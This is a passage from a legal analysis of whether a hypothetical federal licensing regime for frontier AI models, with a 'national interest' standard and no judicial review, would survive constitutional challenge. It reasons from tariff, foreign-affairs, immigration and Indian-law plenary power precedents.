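On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court agreed with them by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for himself and Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson. The statute never mentions tariffs or duties, and the government could not identify any other law in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. Roberts noted that when Congress delegates tariff powers, it uses words such as "duty" and adds limits. One statute, for example, allows a surcharge of up to 15% for 150 days.

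Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of his opinion relying on the major questions doctrine. Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, thought ordinary interpretation was enough. She counted 99 possible powers in the provision, from nine verbs and eleven kinds of transaction, and found that none of the 98 besides the one in dispute involves raising revenue. Jackson also relied on committee reports that described the statute as a power to control or freeze foreign property. The tariff holding is therefore binding, but the major questions discussion is not, because only three justices supported it.

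Justice Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Thomas and Alito. He argued that tariffs are a traditional way of regulating imports, and that President Nixon's lawyers had successfully defended a 10% tariff under the same words in an earlier statute. He thought it odd that a President could block all Chinese products but not impose even a $1 tariff on them. The majority answered that tariffs differ in kind from the listed powers because they raise revenue. That distinction would not help an AI developer much, since a ban on releasing a model raises no revenue and IEEPA expressly lets the President "prevent or prohibit" some transactions.

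The government also argued that no court could review the President's declaration of an emergency. Roberts did not decide whether that was right, but in the three-justice part of his opinion he counted it against the government. On the government's reading of the statute, the President could impose unlimited tariffs after an unreviewable declaration, and Congress could end the emergency only with enough votes to override a veto. An AI statute that barred judicial review might similarly lead some judges to read the Secretary's powers more narrowly.

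Review was slow, however. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the lower courts put their rulings against the tariffs on hold, so the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court's decision. If rulings for an AI developer were put on hold in the same way, its model could be obsolete by the time it finally won.

### Kavanaugh's exception

Kavanaugh had set out his view of foreign affairs eight months earlier, in a concurrence in *Consumers' Research* that no other justice joined. He thought the major questions doctrine reflects Congress's normal intention to make the large domestic policy choices itself, but that in national security and foreign policy Congress normally intends to "give the President substantial authority and flexibility" and states limits when it wants them. He added that the President has some independent powers in these areas without any statute.

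Thomas and Alito joined his dissent, which applied this view to the tariffs. He argued that courts should read foreign-affairs statutes as written, without demanding extra clarity, and noted that the Court had never applied the doctrine in that field.

Roberts, with Gorsuch and Barrett, rejected the exception for tariffs. The government had conceded that the President has no tariff power of his own in peacetime, so the statute could not be supplementing one. Roberts expressly left aside other powers that affect foreign affairs. Gorsuch proposed a general rule under which the doctrine might apply with less force where a statute overlaps with a power the Constitution gives the President, such as command of the armed forces, but a foreign-policy purpose alone would not be enough.

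No majority has accepted or rejected Kavanaugh's exception. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson did not apply the major questions doctrine, so they did not need to consider it. A developer challenging an agency's restrictions could not count on their votes, because Kagan and Sotomayor read broad grants of authority to agencies generously in earlier cases, including *West Virginia*.

### Is a ban on domestic release a foreign-affairs measure?

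Suppose the Secretary used an older statute about foreign threats to stop a developer from releasing a model anywhere in the United States, because hostile governments would use the model.

Her lawyers could argue that a measure may concern foreign affairs even when it controls conduct at home. The resolution in *Curtiss-Wright* banned arms sales made inside the United States. Thomas also cites the 1794 embargo law, which let the President hold even American-owned ships in American ports. The argument is strongest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the numerical values that make it work, because a foreign government could then download them as easily as a customer in Ohio could. Kavanaugh says his exception would apply even where the power has "significant domestic ramifications".

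The developer could answer that the arms resolution identified the foreign buyers. Curtiss-Wright could still sell machine guns to an American police force, whereas a general ban on release would also stop a sale to an American hospital. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Court refused to let President Truman seize domestic steel mills on his own authority, although he said that the Korean War depended on their output. Gorsuch's objection to Kavanaugh's exception applies here too. The Court applied the major questions doctrine to domestic rules about climate change and Covid, even though both were global problems.

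The developer has the better argument if it runs the model on its own servers. It can refuse foreign customers, even if some get around the restriction, so the government could pursue most of its foreign-policy aim without keeping the model from Americans. The government's position is much stronger for published weights, because it can't keep them from foreigners without also keeping them from Americans. Even then, the President has no obvious constitutional power of his own over what an American company sells to other Americans, and Gorsuch would probably rule against the government for that reason.

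IEEPA in particular would be an awkward basis for such an order. The act requires a threat that comes mainly from abroad and a transaction involving property in which a foreigner has an interest. The government could point to the danger of foreign misuse and to a developer's foreign investors. But in the majority part of his opinion, Roberts described the act's verbs as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and a release restricted to American customers does not easily fit that description. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers transfers of sensitive technology to foreigners, is a more natural basis for limiting foreign access.

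If Congress wrote a new licensing statute with a clear standard, most justices would have little need to decide whether it concerned foreign affairs, but Thomas would. In his tariff dissent he argued that the nondelegation doctrine applies only to the power to make rules under which people can lose life, liberty or property. He regards foreign trade as a privilege, so in his view Congress may freely delegate control of it, as it did in 1790 when it let President Washington write the rules for licensed traders with Indian tribes. Gorsuch replied that the Constitution draws no such distinction, and that the oil statute the Court struck down in 1935 covered foreign as well as interstate commerce.

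Thomas treats interstate trade differently from foreign trade. He wrote that Congress cannot delegate its power to regulate interstate trade, even unambiguously. So although he is the justice most willing to let the President control exports of a model, he could be among the least willing to let the Secretary decide whether Americans may buy it.

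## Immigration: the plenary power over noncitizens

The Supreme Court has long treated a foreigner's entry into the country as a privilege, much as Justice Thomas views foreign trade. Officials may refuse entry for secret reasons and without a hearing, and most people they refuse cannot get a court to reconsider. This authority comes from "plenary power", a broad federal authority over a subject or group that courts review lightly or not at all. Congress has given officials more unreviewable discretion over individual people in immigration than in any other field, so a government lawyer defending an unreviewable AI licence would probably look here for precedents.

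### A certificate to return

Chae Chan Ping, a labourer, had lived in San Francisco for twelve years when he sailed for China in June 1887 with a government certificate that entitled him to return. On 1 October 1888, while he was sailing back, Congress cancelled all such certificates. A week later the customs collector refused to let him land.

The Court unanimously upheld the refusal in *The Chinese Exclusion Case* (1889). The Constitution does not expressly give Congress a power to exclude foreigners, but Justice Field reasoned that every independent nation has one, because a nation without it would be under another's control. If Congress considered "foreigners of a different race" a danger, its judgment was "conclusive upon the judiciary", and China could complain through diplomacy. Field described the certificate as a licence that the government could revoke "at any time, at its pleasure".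 Property that people can sell or transfer, he wrote, would have survived the end of a treaty.

The scope of *Chae Chan Ping v. United States* is disputed. *Status Manipulation in Chae Chan Ping v. United States* summarises *The Imaginary Immigration Clause*, by Nikolas Bowie and Norah Rast, as reading the holding narrowly despite Justice Field's sweeping language. Congress itself had made the choice to exclude in 1888, so the case did not settle how much Congress could leave to officials. The Court addressed that question in *Nishimura Ekiu v. United States* (1892), holding that Congress could let an immigration officer make final findings on the facts that determined whether someone could land.

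*Fong Yue Ting v. United States* (1893) extended the power from newcomers to residents. An 1892 act required resident Chinese labourers to obtain a residence certificate within a year. Anyone without one faced deportation unless he had a good excuse and could produce "at least one credible white witness" to his residence. One of the three men who challenged the act had applied for a certificate, but the collector turned him down because his witnesses were Chinese. A marshal arrested the men on 6 May 1893, and the Supreme Court ruled against them nine days later, by five votes to three.

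Justice Gray wrote for the Supreme Court that the powers to exclude and to expel were "but parts of one and the same power". He made an exception for cases where the Constitution requires judges to intervene, so even this opinion did not put officials entirely beyond judicial review. Justice Field dissented because he thought deporting a resident was very different from turning away a newcomer.

### Two people on Ellis Island

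In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down two statutes for delegating too much power. Ellen Knauff later argued that Congress had made the same mistake with immigrant admissions. Born in Germany, she had served with Britain's Royal Air Force during the Second World War and then worked for the US War Department, which rated her work "very good" and "excellent". In 1948 she married an American army veteran and sailed to New York.

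The Attorney General excluded her without a hearing on the basis of confidential information. He acted under a 1941 statute that let the President restrict entry in wartime or during the declared emergency if the President found that "the interests of the United States" required it. The hypothetical AI statute gives the Secretary of Commerce nearly the same standard.

The Court ruled against Knauff by four votes to three in *United States ex rel. Knauff v. Shaughnessy* (1950). Justice Minton rejected the argument that Congress had unconstitutionally delegated legislative power. He wrote that excluding foreigners is partly an executive power that comes with control of foreign affairs, so Congress was directing how the President used a power he already held and could authorise him "in broad terms". This reasoning works only where the President has some power of his own, so it would not easily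 cover sales of AI models between Americans.

Minton also reversed the usual presumption in favour of judicial review, holding that no court could review the exclusion of a noncitizen "unless expressly authorized by law". After a public campaign, Knauff got her hearing, and in 1951 the government's own immigration appeals board found the evidence too weak to keep her out.

Ignatz Mezei had a stronger connection to the United States. He had lived there for 25 years when he left for Europe in 1948, apparently to visit his dying mother, and he spent 19 months in Hungary. When he returned, the Attorney General permanently excluded him, again on confidential information. France, Britain and about a dozen Latin American countries refused to take him, so he stayed on Ellis Island. After 21 months, a district judge ordered his release on bond because the government refused to show its evidence even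 to the judge in private.

The Court reversed that order, five to four, in *Shaughnessy v. United States ex rel. Mezei* (1953). Justice Clark wrote that the government must use fair procedures to expel people who have "passed through our gates, even illegally," but that someone on the "threshold of initial entry" gets only the procedure Congress provides. Clark put Mezei in the second group despite his years in Buffalo, because he had left without re-entry papers and stayed away so long.

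Mezei could still bring a habeas corpus petition, which makes the government justify holding a prisoner, but it did him little good because the Attorney General did not have to reveal the evidence. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Thuraissigiam* (2020), the Court went further and treated a man whom agents caught 25 yards inside the border as though he were still outside.

### How review came back

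Courts regained some power of review through cases brought by American citizens, who have constitutional rights of their own. In 1969 several universities invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist economist, to speak. The law barred advocates of communism unless the Attorney General granted a waiver. He refused, saying that Mandel had broken the conditions of an earlier visit. A group of professors sued, claiming a First Amendment right to hear Mandel in person.

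In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) the Court accepted that the refusal affected the professors' rights but ruled against them, six to three. It held that if the executive gives a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason, meaning one that is valid as stated and offered in good faith, judges will not look behind it or weigh it against the citizens' interest in free speech. The Court did not decide what would happen if the government gave no reason.

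*Fiallo v. Bell* (1977) applied this test to an act of Congress. Children born outside marriage could get an immigration preference through their mothers but not through their fathers. The Court upheld this distinction, which would have been hard to defend in domestic law. But in a footnote, it rejected the government's claim that judges had no role and accepted a "limited judicial responsibility" under the Constitution.

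Noncitizens already inside the country fared better in court. Kestutis Zadvydas, born to Lithuanian parents in a German camp for displaced people, had lived in the United States since childhood and had a long criminal record. The government ordered him deported and kept him in custody when neither Germany nor Lithuania would accept him. The detention statute set no time limit, but in *Zadvydas v. Davis* (2001) five justices read one into it, partly because the Fifth Amendment guarantees due process to every "person" in the country. They allowed detention for as long as deportation reasonably required and presumed that six months was reasonable.

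A separate clause barred review of decisions that the law left to the Attorney General's discretion. Justice Breyer held that the clause did not apply, because the extent of an official's authority "is not a matter of discretion". If an AI statute barred review only of the Secretary's discretionary decisions, a developer could use this reasoning to argue in court that its protein-design system needed no licence. The same reasoning would help much less against a bar on reviewing "any determination", the wording that defeated the plaintiffs in *Mullin*.

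The President's broadest power in this field comes from a 1952 provision that lets him suspend the entry of any noncitizens whose admission he finds "detrimental to the interests of the United States". Lawfare, a legal publication, notes that the provision resembles the rules that kept Knauff out. In 2017 President Trump used it to restrict travel from eight countries, most of them predominantly Muslim. Hawaii sued, arguing that he had exceeded the statute and that his real motive was hostility to Muslims, whose entry he had promised as a candidate to stop.

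The Court upheld the restrictions by five votes to four in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018). The government had argued that judges could not hear even the statutory claim. Chief Justice Roberts assumed that they could, but rejected the claim because the provision "exudes deference to the President in every clause". On the religious claim, he went a little further than *Mandel* required by considering the President's statements. But he held that the policy would stand if it could reasonably be understood to rest on something other than religious hostility, and that the national security justification met that test.

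Courts scrutinize individual visa refusals even less. Under a doctrine called consular nonreviewability, they do not review a consular officer's decision to refuse a visa, with a possible exception where the refusal burdens a citizen's own constitutional rights. Sandra Muñoz, an American, tried to use the exception after an officer refused her Salvadoran husband a visa. The government later explained that the officer believed he belonged to the MS-13 gang, which he denied.

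The Supreme Court ruled against Muñoz, six to three, in *Department of State v. Muñoz* (2024). Justice Barrett, writing for five justices, held that a citizen has no fundamental right to have a noncitizen spouse admitted. Without that right, Muñoz had no basis for her claim, so Barrett did not need to test the officer's reason. Barrett cited *Knauff* as good law.

### The Alien Enemies Act, 2025 and 2026

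The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 applies during a declared war, or when a "foreign nation or government" attempts or threatens an "invasion or predatory incursion". The President may then detain and deport that nation's citizens. Before 2025, presidents had used it only in the War of 1812 and the two world wars. In *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948) the Court refused to review the Attorney General's judgment that a particular German was dangerous, or the President's position that the war continued after the fighting had stopped.

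On 14 March 2025 President Trump invoked the act against members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. The next day the government sent 251 detained Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador, according to *W.M.M. v. Trump*, an account by the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal group that filed briefs for the detainees. Other detainees sued in Washington under the APA to stop further removals.

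In *Trump v. J. G. G.* (2025) the Court held by five votes to four that people detained under the Alien Enemies Act had to file habeas petitions in Texas, where the government was holding them. The justices disagreed about where and how the detainees had to sue, but Justice Kavanaugh noted that all nine agreed that judicial review was available. Courts could consider "questions of interpretation and constitutionality" and whether a particular detainee was an alien enemy. The government also had to give detainees enough notice to file. In May 2025 the Court found that about a day's notice, with no information on how to object, was not enough.

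That left open whether a gang's activities could count as an invasion. Lawfare reports that in September 2025 a three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit treated the President's findings of fact as unreviewable. The panel still interpreted the act's words itself and, by two votes to one, "found no invasion or predatory incursion", as quoted in WBHM's *Trump cannot use Alien Enemies Act to deport Venezuelan gang members*. The full court set that ruling aside to hear the case again.

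In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) dismissed the appeal without deciding whether the proclamation was lawful. The government had by then deported all three named detainees under ordinary immigration law, so the court could no longer grant them relief. According to Law & Crime, Judge Ho wrote separately that he would have ruled for the executive.

The law professor Steve Vladeck, a critic of the policy, thinks the government ended the case because it expected to lose in the Supreme Court. He writes that, by every public indication, it has deported nobody under the act since 15 March 2025. His account of the motive is an inference, but no binding decision stops a president from trying the same theory again. The Secretary could attempt something similar by granting a developer's licence just before judgment, although courts are often reluctant to dismiss a case when a defendant has stopped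 the disputed conduct only to avoid a ruling.

*J. G. G.* is the more useful precedent for a developer. Judges could still decide what a 1798 statute written for enemy nationals meant and whether it covered the person before them. The protein-design complaint raises the same kind of issue. But the 1798 statute has no clause barring review, and habeas is available only to someone in custody. A company that has lost its licence is not in custody, so if Congress barred review under the APA, the company could not turn to habeas as the detainees did.

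Noncitizens inside the country can also lose constitutional challenges. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit upheld the constitutionality of the Trump administration's immigration detentions, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center, and the Eighth Circuit is considering a due process challenge to detention during deportation proceedings.

### The territories

Residents of the island territories also have reduced constitutional protection. In the Insular Cases, which followed the United States' taking of Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines from Spain in 1898, the Court held that Congress could govern such places without applying the whole Constitution. One of them, *Downes v. Bidwell* (1901), allowed a special duty on oranges shipped from Puerto Rico to New York. In *United States v. Vaello Madero* (2022), the government sued a man for more than $28,000 in disability benefits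 he had received after moving from New York to Puerto Rico, where Congress does not offer them. The Court ruled 8–1 for the government because Puerto Rico residents' exemption from most federal income tax gave Congress a rational basis for the difference. It relied on the Constitution's Territory Clause and later precedents rather than the Insular Cases, which Justice Gorsuch urged it to overrule. This power applies only in the territories, so it would not reach a developer in California, and it did not stop the courts from hearing Vaello Madero's claim.

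### Could the power reach an AI developer?

The government's simplest argument, which is weak, is that a licence to release a frontier model is a privilege, like admission, which officials may refuse or revoke as they please. In the early 1970s the Court stopped deciding domestic due process claims by asking whether someone had a "right" or a "privilege". In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), for example, it held that Georgia could not suspend a driver's licence without first giving the driver a meaningful hearing. A developer whose licence the Secretary withdrew after release could make a similar claim. A first-time applicant would find this harder, because a "national interest" standard does not entitle anyone to a licence. The applicant could reply, though, that it had been free to release models before Congress required a licence.

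The government's better argument is that Americans lost many of these cases. The professors in *Mandel* had First Amendment rights, but the Court still accepted the Attorney General's reason without testing it. Judges defer on immigration partly because officials rely on secret information and predictions of danger, which would probably also matter in judging what a model could help a terrorist do. The Court has also applied the power to businesses, as in *Oceanic Steam Navigation Co. v. Stranahan* (1909), where it let customs officials fine a shipping company for bringing in immigrants with contagious diseases, without a court first deciding the facts.

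If a court accepted this argument, the developer's retaliation complaint would probably fail. The Secretary could say that the refusal served national security, and the judge would not ask whether she was really punishing the chief executive for criticising the President.

The argument fails because in these cases the government was using its power over someone else's admission. Mandel had no constitutional right to enter, and the professors lost a speaker they had no power to admit. Muñoz lost because the Court found that none of her own rights was at stake. The shipping company's fines, too, were a condition of carrying immigrants into the country. A licensing order would directly restrict an American company's own business, and companies have First and Fifth Amendment rights. Courts have not settled whether releasing a model is protected speech, but the CEO's criticism of the President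 plainly is.

*TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) supports this distinction. Citing national security, Congress had required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban. The Court upheld the law unanimously, but it assumed that the First Amendment applied and examined whether the law served an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. It did not use the *Mandel* test. If a company with a Chinese parent could get that level of review, a domestic AI developer should get at least as much for a comparable claim.

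The government also has an argument that applies regardless of nationality. In *Fong Yue Ting*, Gray quoted an 1856 decision that Congress cannot take ordinary common-law disputes away from the courts but may decide whether courts hear disputes over "public rights", such as claims for customs refunds. Since Congress would have created the AI licence, a government lawyer could call it a public right. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), however, the Court confined the doctrine largely to historical categories, including immigration, customs and relations with Indian tribes, and told judges to presume that a case belongs in court.

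The Constitutional Accountability Center reports that the justices heard argument on 10 November 2026 on how that doctrine applies to employers who benefit from immigrant labour. A broad ruling for the government could let agencies, rather than courts, make the first decision in more disputes with American businesses. It would not by itself remove courts' power to review those decisions.

The immigration cases apply more readily to foreigners in the AI industry. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a developer based in China would have much less constitutional protection than one in San Francisco. An order that kept foreign nationals from using an American model, like the June 2026 export order, would be a closer case because it would also restrict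 the American company.

Even without a licensing law, officials could harm a developer by refusing visas to researchers it wanted to hire from abroad. Much like Mandel's hosts, the company would have to show that the refusals burdened its own constitutional rights, and even then it would usually lose if the government gave a reason that looked legitimate.

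## Indian tribes: plenary power and the trust-land case

The Supreme Court has also called Congress's power over Indian tribes "plenary", and for decades it mostly deferred to Congress on how to use that power. It has since allowed constitutional claims in this area. In a lawsuit over 91 acres in South Dakota, the government defended a very loose standard while denying that any court could review how officials applied it. A frontier-model statute that set a "national interest" test and barred judicial review would combine the same two features.

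### From Lone Wolf to Brackeen

In an 1867 treaty the United States promised the Kiowas and Comanches that nobody could take land from their reservation unless three-fourths of the adult men agreed in writing. In 1892 federal commissioners collected signatures for a plan to divide the reservation, in what is now Oklahoma, into individual plots and open the rest to settlers. Congress enacted a version of the plan in 1900. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued the Secretary of the Interior, alleging that the commissioners had used fraud and still fallen short of three-fourths.

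The Court ruled against Lone Wolf in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) without examining the fraud. Justice White wrote that Congress's power over tribal relations was political and "not subject to be controlled by the judicial department". Congress could therefore override the treaty, and judges would presume that it had acted in good faith. Five weeks earlier, in *Cherokee Nation v. Hitchcock*, a case about a law that let the Secretary lease out the Cherokees' mineral land, the Court had called the power over tribal property "political and administrative in its nature".

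The Court retreated in *Delaware Tribal Business Committee v. Weeks* (1977). Congress had divided money that the government owed the Delawares for breaking an 1854 treaty, giving shares to two groups in Oklahoma and nothing to the Kansas Delawares, whose ancestors had stayed behind and become citizens. The Kansas group claimed a denial of equal protection, and its opponents cited *Lone Wolf* to argue that courts could not review the law. Justice Brennan answered that *Lone Wolf* concerned the power to break treaties and did not stop judges from testing laws about Indians against the Constitution. The Kansas group still lost, because the Court found that Congress had a rational reason for leaving it out.

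In *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980) the tribe won. An 1868 treaty had given the Sioux the same three-fourths rule. After prospectors found gold in the Black Hills, the government got signatures from only about a tenth of the adult men, and in 1877 Congress took the land anyway. The Court held 8–1 that the government owed compensation of $17.1 million plus a century of interest. Justice Blackmun refused to presume good faith as *Lone Wolf* had, and he said the idea that courts cannot review dealings with tribes had long been discredited. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land back.

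EBSCO's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* notes that the Court has never overruled *Lone Wolf*, and Congress can still break a treaty by statute. But courts now hear claims that Congress or an official violated the Constitution, even in a field where the Court calls Congress's power plenary.

### What the power rests on

The Constitution mentions tribes when it lets Congress regulate commerce "with the Indian Tribes". It also lets the President make treaties with the Senate's consent, and the United States made hundreds with tribes before Congress ended the practice in 1871. For a long time the Supreme Court did not rely on either provision alone. In *United States v. Kagama* (1886), which upheld a federal law on murders of Indians by other Indians on reservations, it reasoned from the fact that the tribes lived within the United States, owed no allegiance to any state, and depended on the federal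 government for protection.

In *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023), Texas and several foster and adoptive parents challenged a 1978 law that gives Indian families and tribes priority when a state court places an Indian child. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that Congress had the power to pass it. Justice Barrett traced that power to the commerce clause, the treaty power, the structure of the Constitution and the government's long-standing duty of trust towards the tribes. She wrote that the power has limits but acknowledged that earlier decisions had not defined them. Justice Gorsuch, who concurred, and Justice Thomas, who dissented, both doubted that the Constitution gives Congress any general power over tribes.

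The challengers in *Brackeen* also argued that one section unlawfully delegated power by letting tribes change the order of priority. The Court did not reach that argument because no party had standing to raise it. The South Dakota litigation is still the best evidence of how loosely Congress may delegate in this field.

### Ninety-one acres in Oacoma

The Indian Reorganization Act of 1934 ended the policy of dividing up reservations, which Lone Wolf had fought. Under that policy, Indian landholdings had shrunk from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million. Section 5 of the act authorises the Secretary of the Interior, "in his discretion", to acquire land "for the purpose of providing land for Indians". The United States holds the title in trust, and state and local governments cannot tax the land. Congress capped the money for purchases at $2 million a year and defined who counted as an Indian.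 The act did not specify which land the Secretary should choose, how much, or for what use, and it included no provision barring judicial review.

In March 1990 the Lower Brule Sioux Tribe asked the Secretary to take 91 acres into trust for an industrial park. The land lay beside an interstate highway, seven miles from the reservation and partly inside the city of Oacoma. The state and the city objected that they would lose tax revenue and perhaps the power to regulate the site. The department approved the request that December without telling them, and its internal appeals board said it had no jurisdiction over the official who had signed the approval. The state and the city sued in July 1992, and in November the department took title.

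The government asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that section 5 committed the decision to agency discretion and that section 701(a)(2) of the APA therefore exempted it from review. The judge instead dismissed the case because of the Quiet Title Act, a 1972 law that lets people sue the United States over who owns land but excludes Indian trust land. He read that exclusion as blocking the APA claims too. He also held that section 5 was a valid delegation.

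The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for South Dakota and six other states, reversed by two votes to one in *State of South Dakota v. United States Department of the Interior* (1995). Judge Loken wrote that section 5, read literally, would let the Secretary buy the Empire State Building as a wedding present for a tribal chief. Committee reports from 1934 suggested a narrower aim of giving landless Indians somewhere to farm and graze animals, and he might have read that limit into the statute if the Secretary had followed it. But the department's regulations did not restrict the purpose of an acquisition, and an earlier Eighth Circuit decision had approved a broad reading. So he read section 5 literally and held that it set no intelligible principle.

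Loken also relied on the government's claim that no court could review the decision. He quoted a concurrence in which Justice Marshall wrote that judicial review "perfects" a delegation by keeping the official within the statute. Loken reasoned that a Secretary who denied that courts had this role invited "a particularly close look" at the delegation. The result, he wrote, was "an agency fiefdom whose boundaries were never established by Congress".

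Judge Murphy, dissenting, thought her colleagues should have decided whether the APA allowed review before deciding whether the delegation was valid, since the first answer affected the second. Instead they had relied on the Secretary's "mere assertion" that the APA did not allow it. This is a serious criticism, because Loken counted the absence of judicial review against the statute even though he doubted, in a footnote, that the Quiet Title Act blocked the suit, so review may well have been available.

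### The government changes its position

Five months later the Interior Department adopted a rule requiring it to announce each decision and wait at least 30 days before taking title, to give opponents time to sue. In the preamble, Sheppard (1996), a lawyer at the department, stated that the Indian Reorganization Act does not bar review and that these decisions are not committed to agency discretion. The government had told the district judge the opposite two years earlier.

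It then asked the Supreme Court to cancel the Eighth Circuit's ruling so that the Secretary could reconsider under the new rule. The Court did so in a short order without reasons, *Department of the Interior v. South Dakota* (1996). The ruling against section 5 therefore has no force as precedent.

Justice Scalia dissented, joined by Justices O'Connor and Thomas. He said the order rewarded the government for going "for broke" in the appeals court and retreating to a milder position only after it lost. The concession did not help South Dakota, because the government still maintained that nobody could sue once title had passed. He also thought that review available only because the Secretary chose to give advance notice could not make a statute constitutional. More broadly, he could not see why the availability of judicial review mattered to the delegation issue.

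Scalia and Loken thus disagreed about whether a loose standard is harder to defend without judicial review, which the broadcasting and nuclear cases leave open. Neither opinion binds a court today. Scalia's objection to the new rule is more useful for judging an AI statute. If Congress barred review and the Secretary of Commerce promised by regulation to let developers sue, that promise should not count in the statute's favour, since the Secretary could withdraw it.

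### The second lawsuit

The land came out of trust in 1997, and the tribe applied again, now planning a visitor centre and a circle of tipis to draw tourists from the highway. The department found that the county and city would lose $2,587.02 in taxes. It approved the application, and the state sued again.

In 2005, a different Eighth Circuit panel unanimously upheld section 5 in *South Dakota v. United States Department of the Interior*. Judge Wollman found an intelligible principle by reading the phrase about land for Indians alongside the rest of the act and its history, which showed that Congress wanted to give Indians enough land to support themselves and to repair the damage from the earlier policy. He added that the power, though broad, did not extend to the whole national economy as the codes in *Schechter* had. He gave the department's regulations no weight because the Supreme Court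 had held in 2001 that an agency cannot cure an invalid delegation by limiting its own power.

Wollman then reviewed the decision under the APA and found that neither exception to review applied. He judged the approval reasonable because the department had considered the tribe's need, the lost taxes and possible conflicts over jurisdiction. Loken, by then the chief judge, wanted the full court to rehear the case, but it declined, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in 2006. The appeals court had upheld a very loose standard and also enforced it, so it had no reason to decide whether section 5 would have been constitutional if it had barred judicial review.

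Other appeals courts agreed about the standard. The First and Tenth Circuits had already upheld section 5, and the D.C. Circuit did the same, over a dissent, in *Michigan Gambling Opposition v. Kempthorne* (2008). According to the losing side's *Petition for Cert*, 24 states had asked the Supreme Court to strike the section down, but the Court has not taken up the issue.

But the Supreme Court has enforced one of section 5's limits. The act covers members of recognised tribes "now under Federal jurisdiction". In *Carcieri v. Salazar* (2009) the Court held that "now" meant 1934, so the Secretary could not take land into trust for Rhode Island's Narragansett Tribe, which the government had not recognised until 1983. The definition limited the Secretary's power in a way that the act's general purpose probably would not have. A developer that argued its protein-design system was not a "general-purpose"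 model would be making the same kind of claim, provided that a court could hear it.

David Patchak lived near the Michigan site in the 2008 case and opposed a casino there. In 2012 the Supreme Court let him sue although the government had already taken title, and the Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Land Acquisitions* (2013) dropped the 30-day wait as no longer necessary. In 2014, with his suit still pending, Congress ordered the federal courts to dismiss any case about that piece of land. The Supreme Court upheld the order by six votes to three in *Patchak v. Zinke* (2018), without a majority opinion. Four of the six justices reasoned that Congress may take away a court's jurisdiction unless doing so violates another part of the Constitution. The other two relied on the government's immunity from suit. Congress might try the same with a pending challenge to an AI licence, but a developer with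 a free speech claim would have a constitutional argument that Patchak lacked.

### A health programme for children

From 1978 the Indian Health Service, a federal agency, ran a programme in the Southwest that diagnosed and treated Indian children with disabilities. In 1985 it ended the programme and moved the staff to a nationwide effort. Children who had been eligible sued and won in the lower courts, but in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) the Supreme Court unanimously reversed on their APA claim, holding that the decision to end the programme was committed to agency discretion.

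The Court based its decision on how the programme was funded. Congress gave the Service a lump sum each year under statutes that referred only in general terms to Indian health and did not mention the children's programme. The Service had described the programme to congressional committees, but statements to committees and committee reports do not bind an agency. Justice Souter compared the Service's decision to the refusal to enforce in *Heckler v. Chaney*, because an agency with a fixed budget has to weigh one need against another, and a court has no standard for judging that choice. The government's special duty to Indians did not supply a standard either, since the Service had shifted its effort from some Indians to Indians nationwide.

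Souter noted two limits on this discretion. An agency must still follow any statutory instructions on how to spend the money, and under *Webster* the children could still pursue constitutional claims, which Souter left to the lower court.

Under *Vigil*, if the Commerce Department used general funds to test models free of charge and then stopped, a developer that had relied on the service probably could not challenge the choice under the APA. A licence refusal is different because the Secretary would be applying a legal test to one company and stopping it from doing business, rather than dividing up a budget. Cutting the testing staff until licence applications went unanswered could have the same effect as refusing them. But the APA lets courts order an agency to take a step that a statute requires, so a developer could sue if the agency missed a deadline set by the licensing statute.

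### Could Congress create a special status for AI developers?

If Congress declared that frontier developers were "national AI institutions" under federal protection and that its power over them was plenary, it would gain little regulatory power, since selling access to a model across state lines is already interstate commerce, which Congress can regulate. The aim would be to make judges as cautious about reviewing federal power over developers as they have been about reviewing federal power over tribes.

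That caution came from facts that Congress did not create by statute. Tribes governed themselves before the Constitution existed, and the United States dealt with them by treaty. *United States v. Sandoval* (1913) let Congress apply a liquor ban to the Pueblos of New Mexico, but the Court warned that Congress could not extend this power to a group by "arbitrarily calling them an Indian tribe". An AI company is usually a corporation formed under state law, and relabeling it would not give it a history of self-government or treaties.

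In *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2006), which opposed South Dakota's last appeal, Clement, Wooldridge and colleagues argued for the government that broad delegations are especially appropriate where the executive has historically had wide authority, as it has over Indian land. They cited *Curtiss-Wright* and a 1975 decision that let tribes regulate alcohol partly because tribes have authority of their own. No official has a comparable history of supervising AI models. The Eighth Circuit did not need the government's argument in 2005, because it upheld section 5 under the ordinary test.

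Congress would do better to offer federal charters, as it does to banks. In *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), officials had taken control of a federally chartered savings association in California under a statute that barely said when they could. The Court upheld the statute, reasoning that long-established practice in supervising banks made up for the missing detail. It added that people who had accepted the benefits of a federal charter could not challenge its conditions. Congress could offer AI developers a charter with real advantages, such as access to government computing or protection from state regulation, in return for accepting the Secretary's control.

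Such a charter would be weaker than the one in *Fahey*, because there is no long practice of supervising frontier models that a court could use to fill the gaps. If every developer needed a charter to release a model, it would also be hard to say that any of them had accepted its terms voluntarily. Even a voluntary charter would not let the Secretary punish criticism of the President. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), a Texas state college had declined to renew the contract of a teacher who publicly opposed its governing board. The Court held that he could bring a free speech claim even if he had no right to the job.

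## Price controls and emergency drug bans: review postponed

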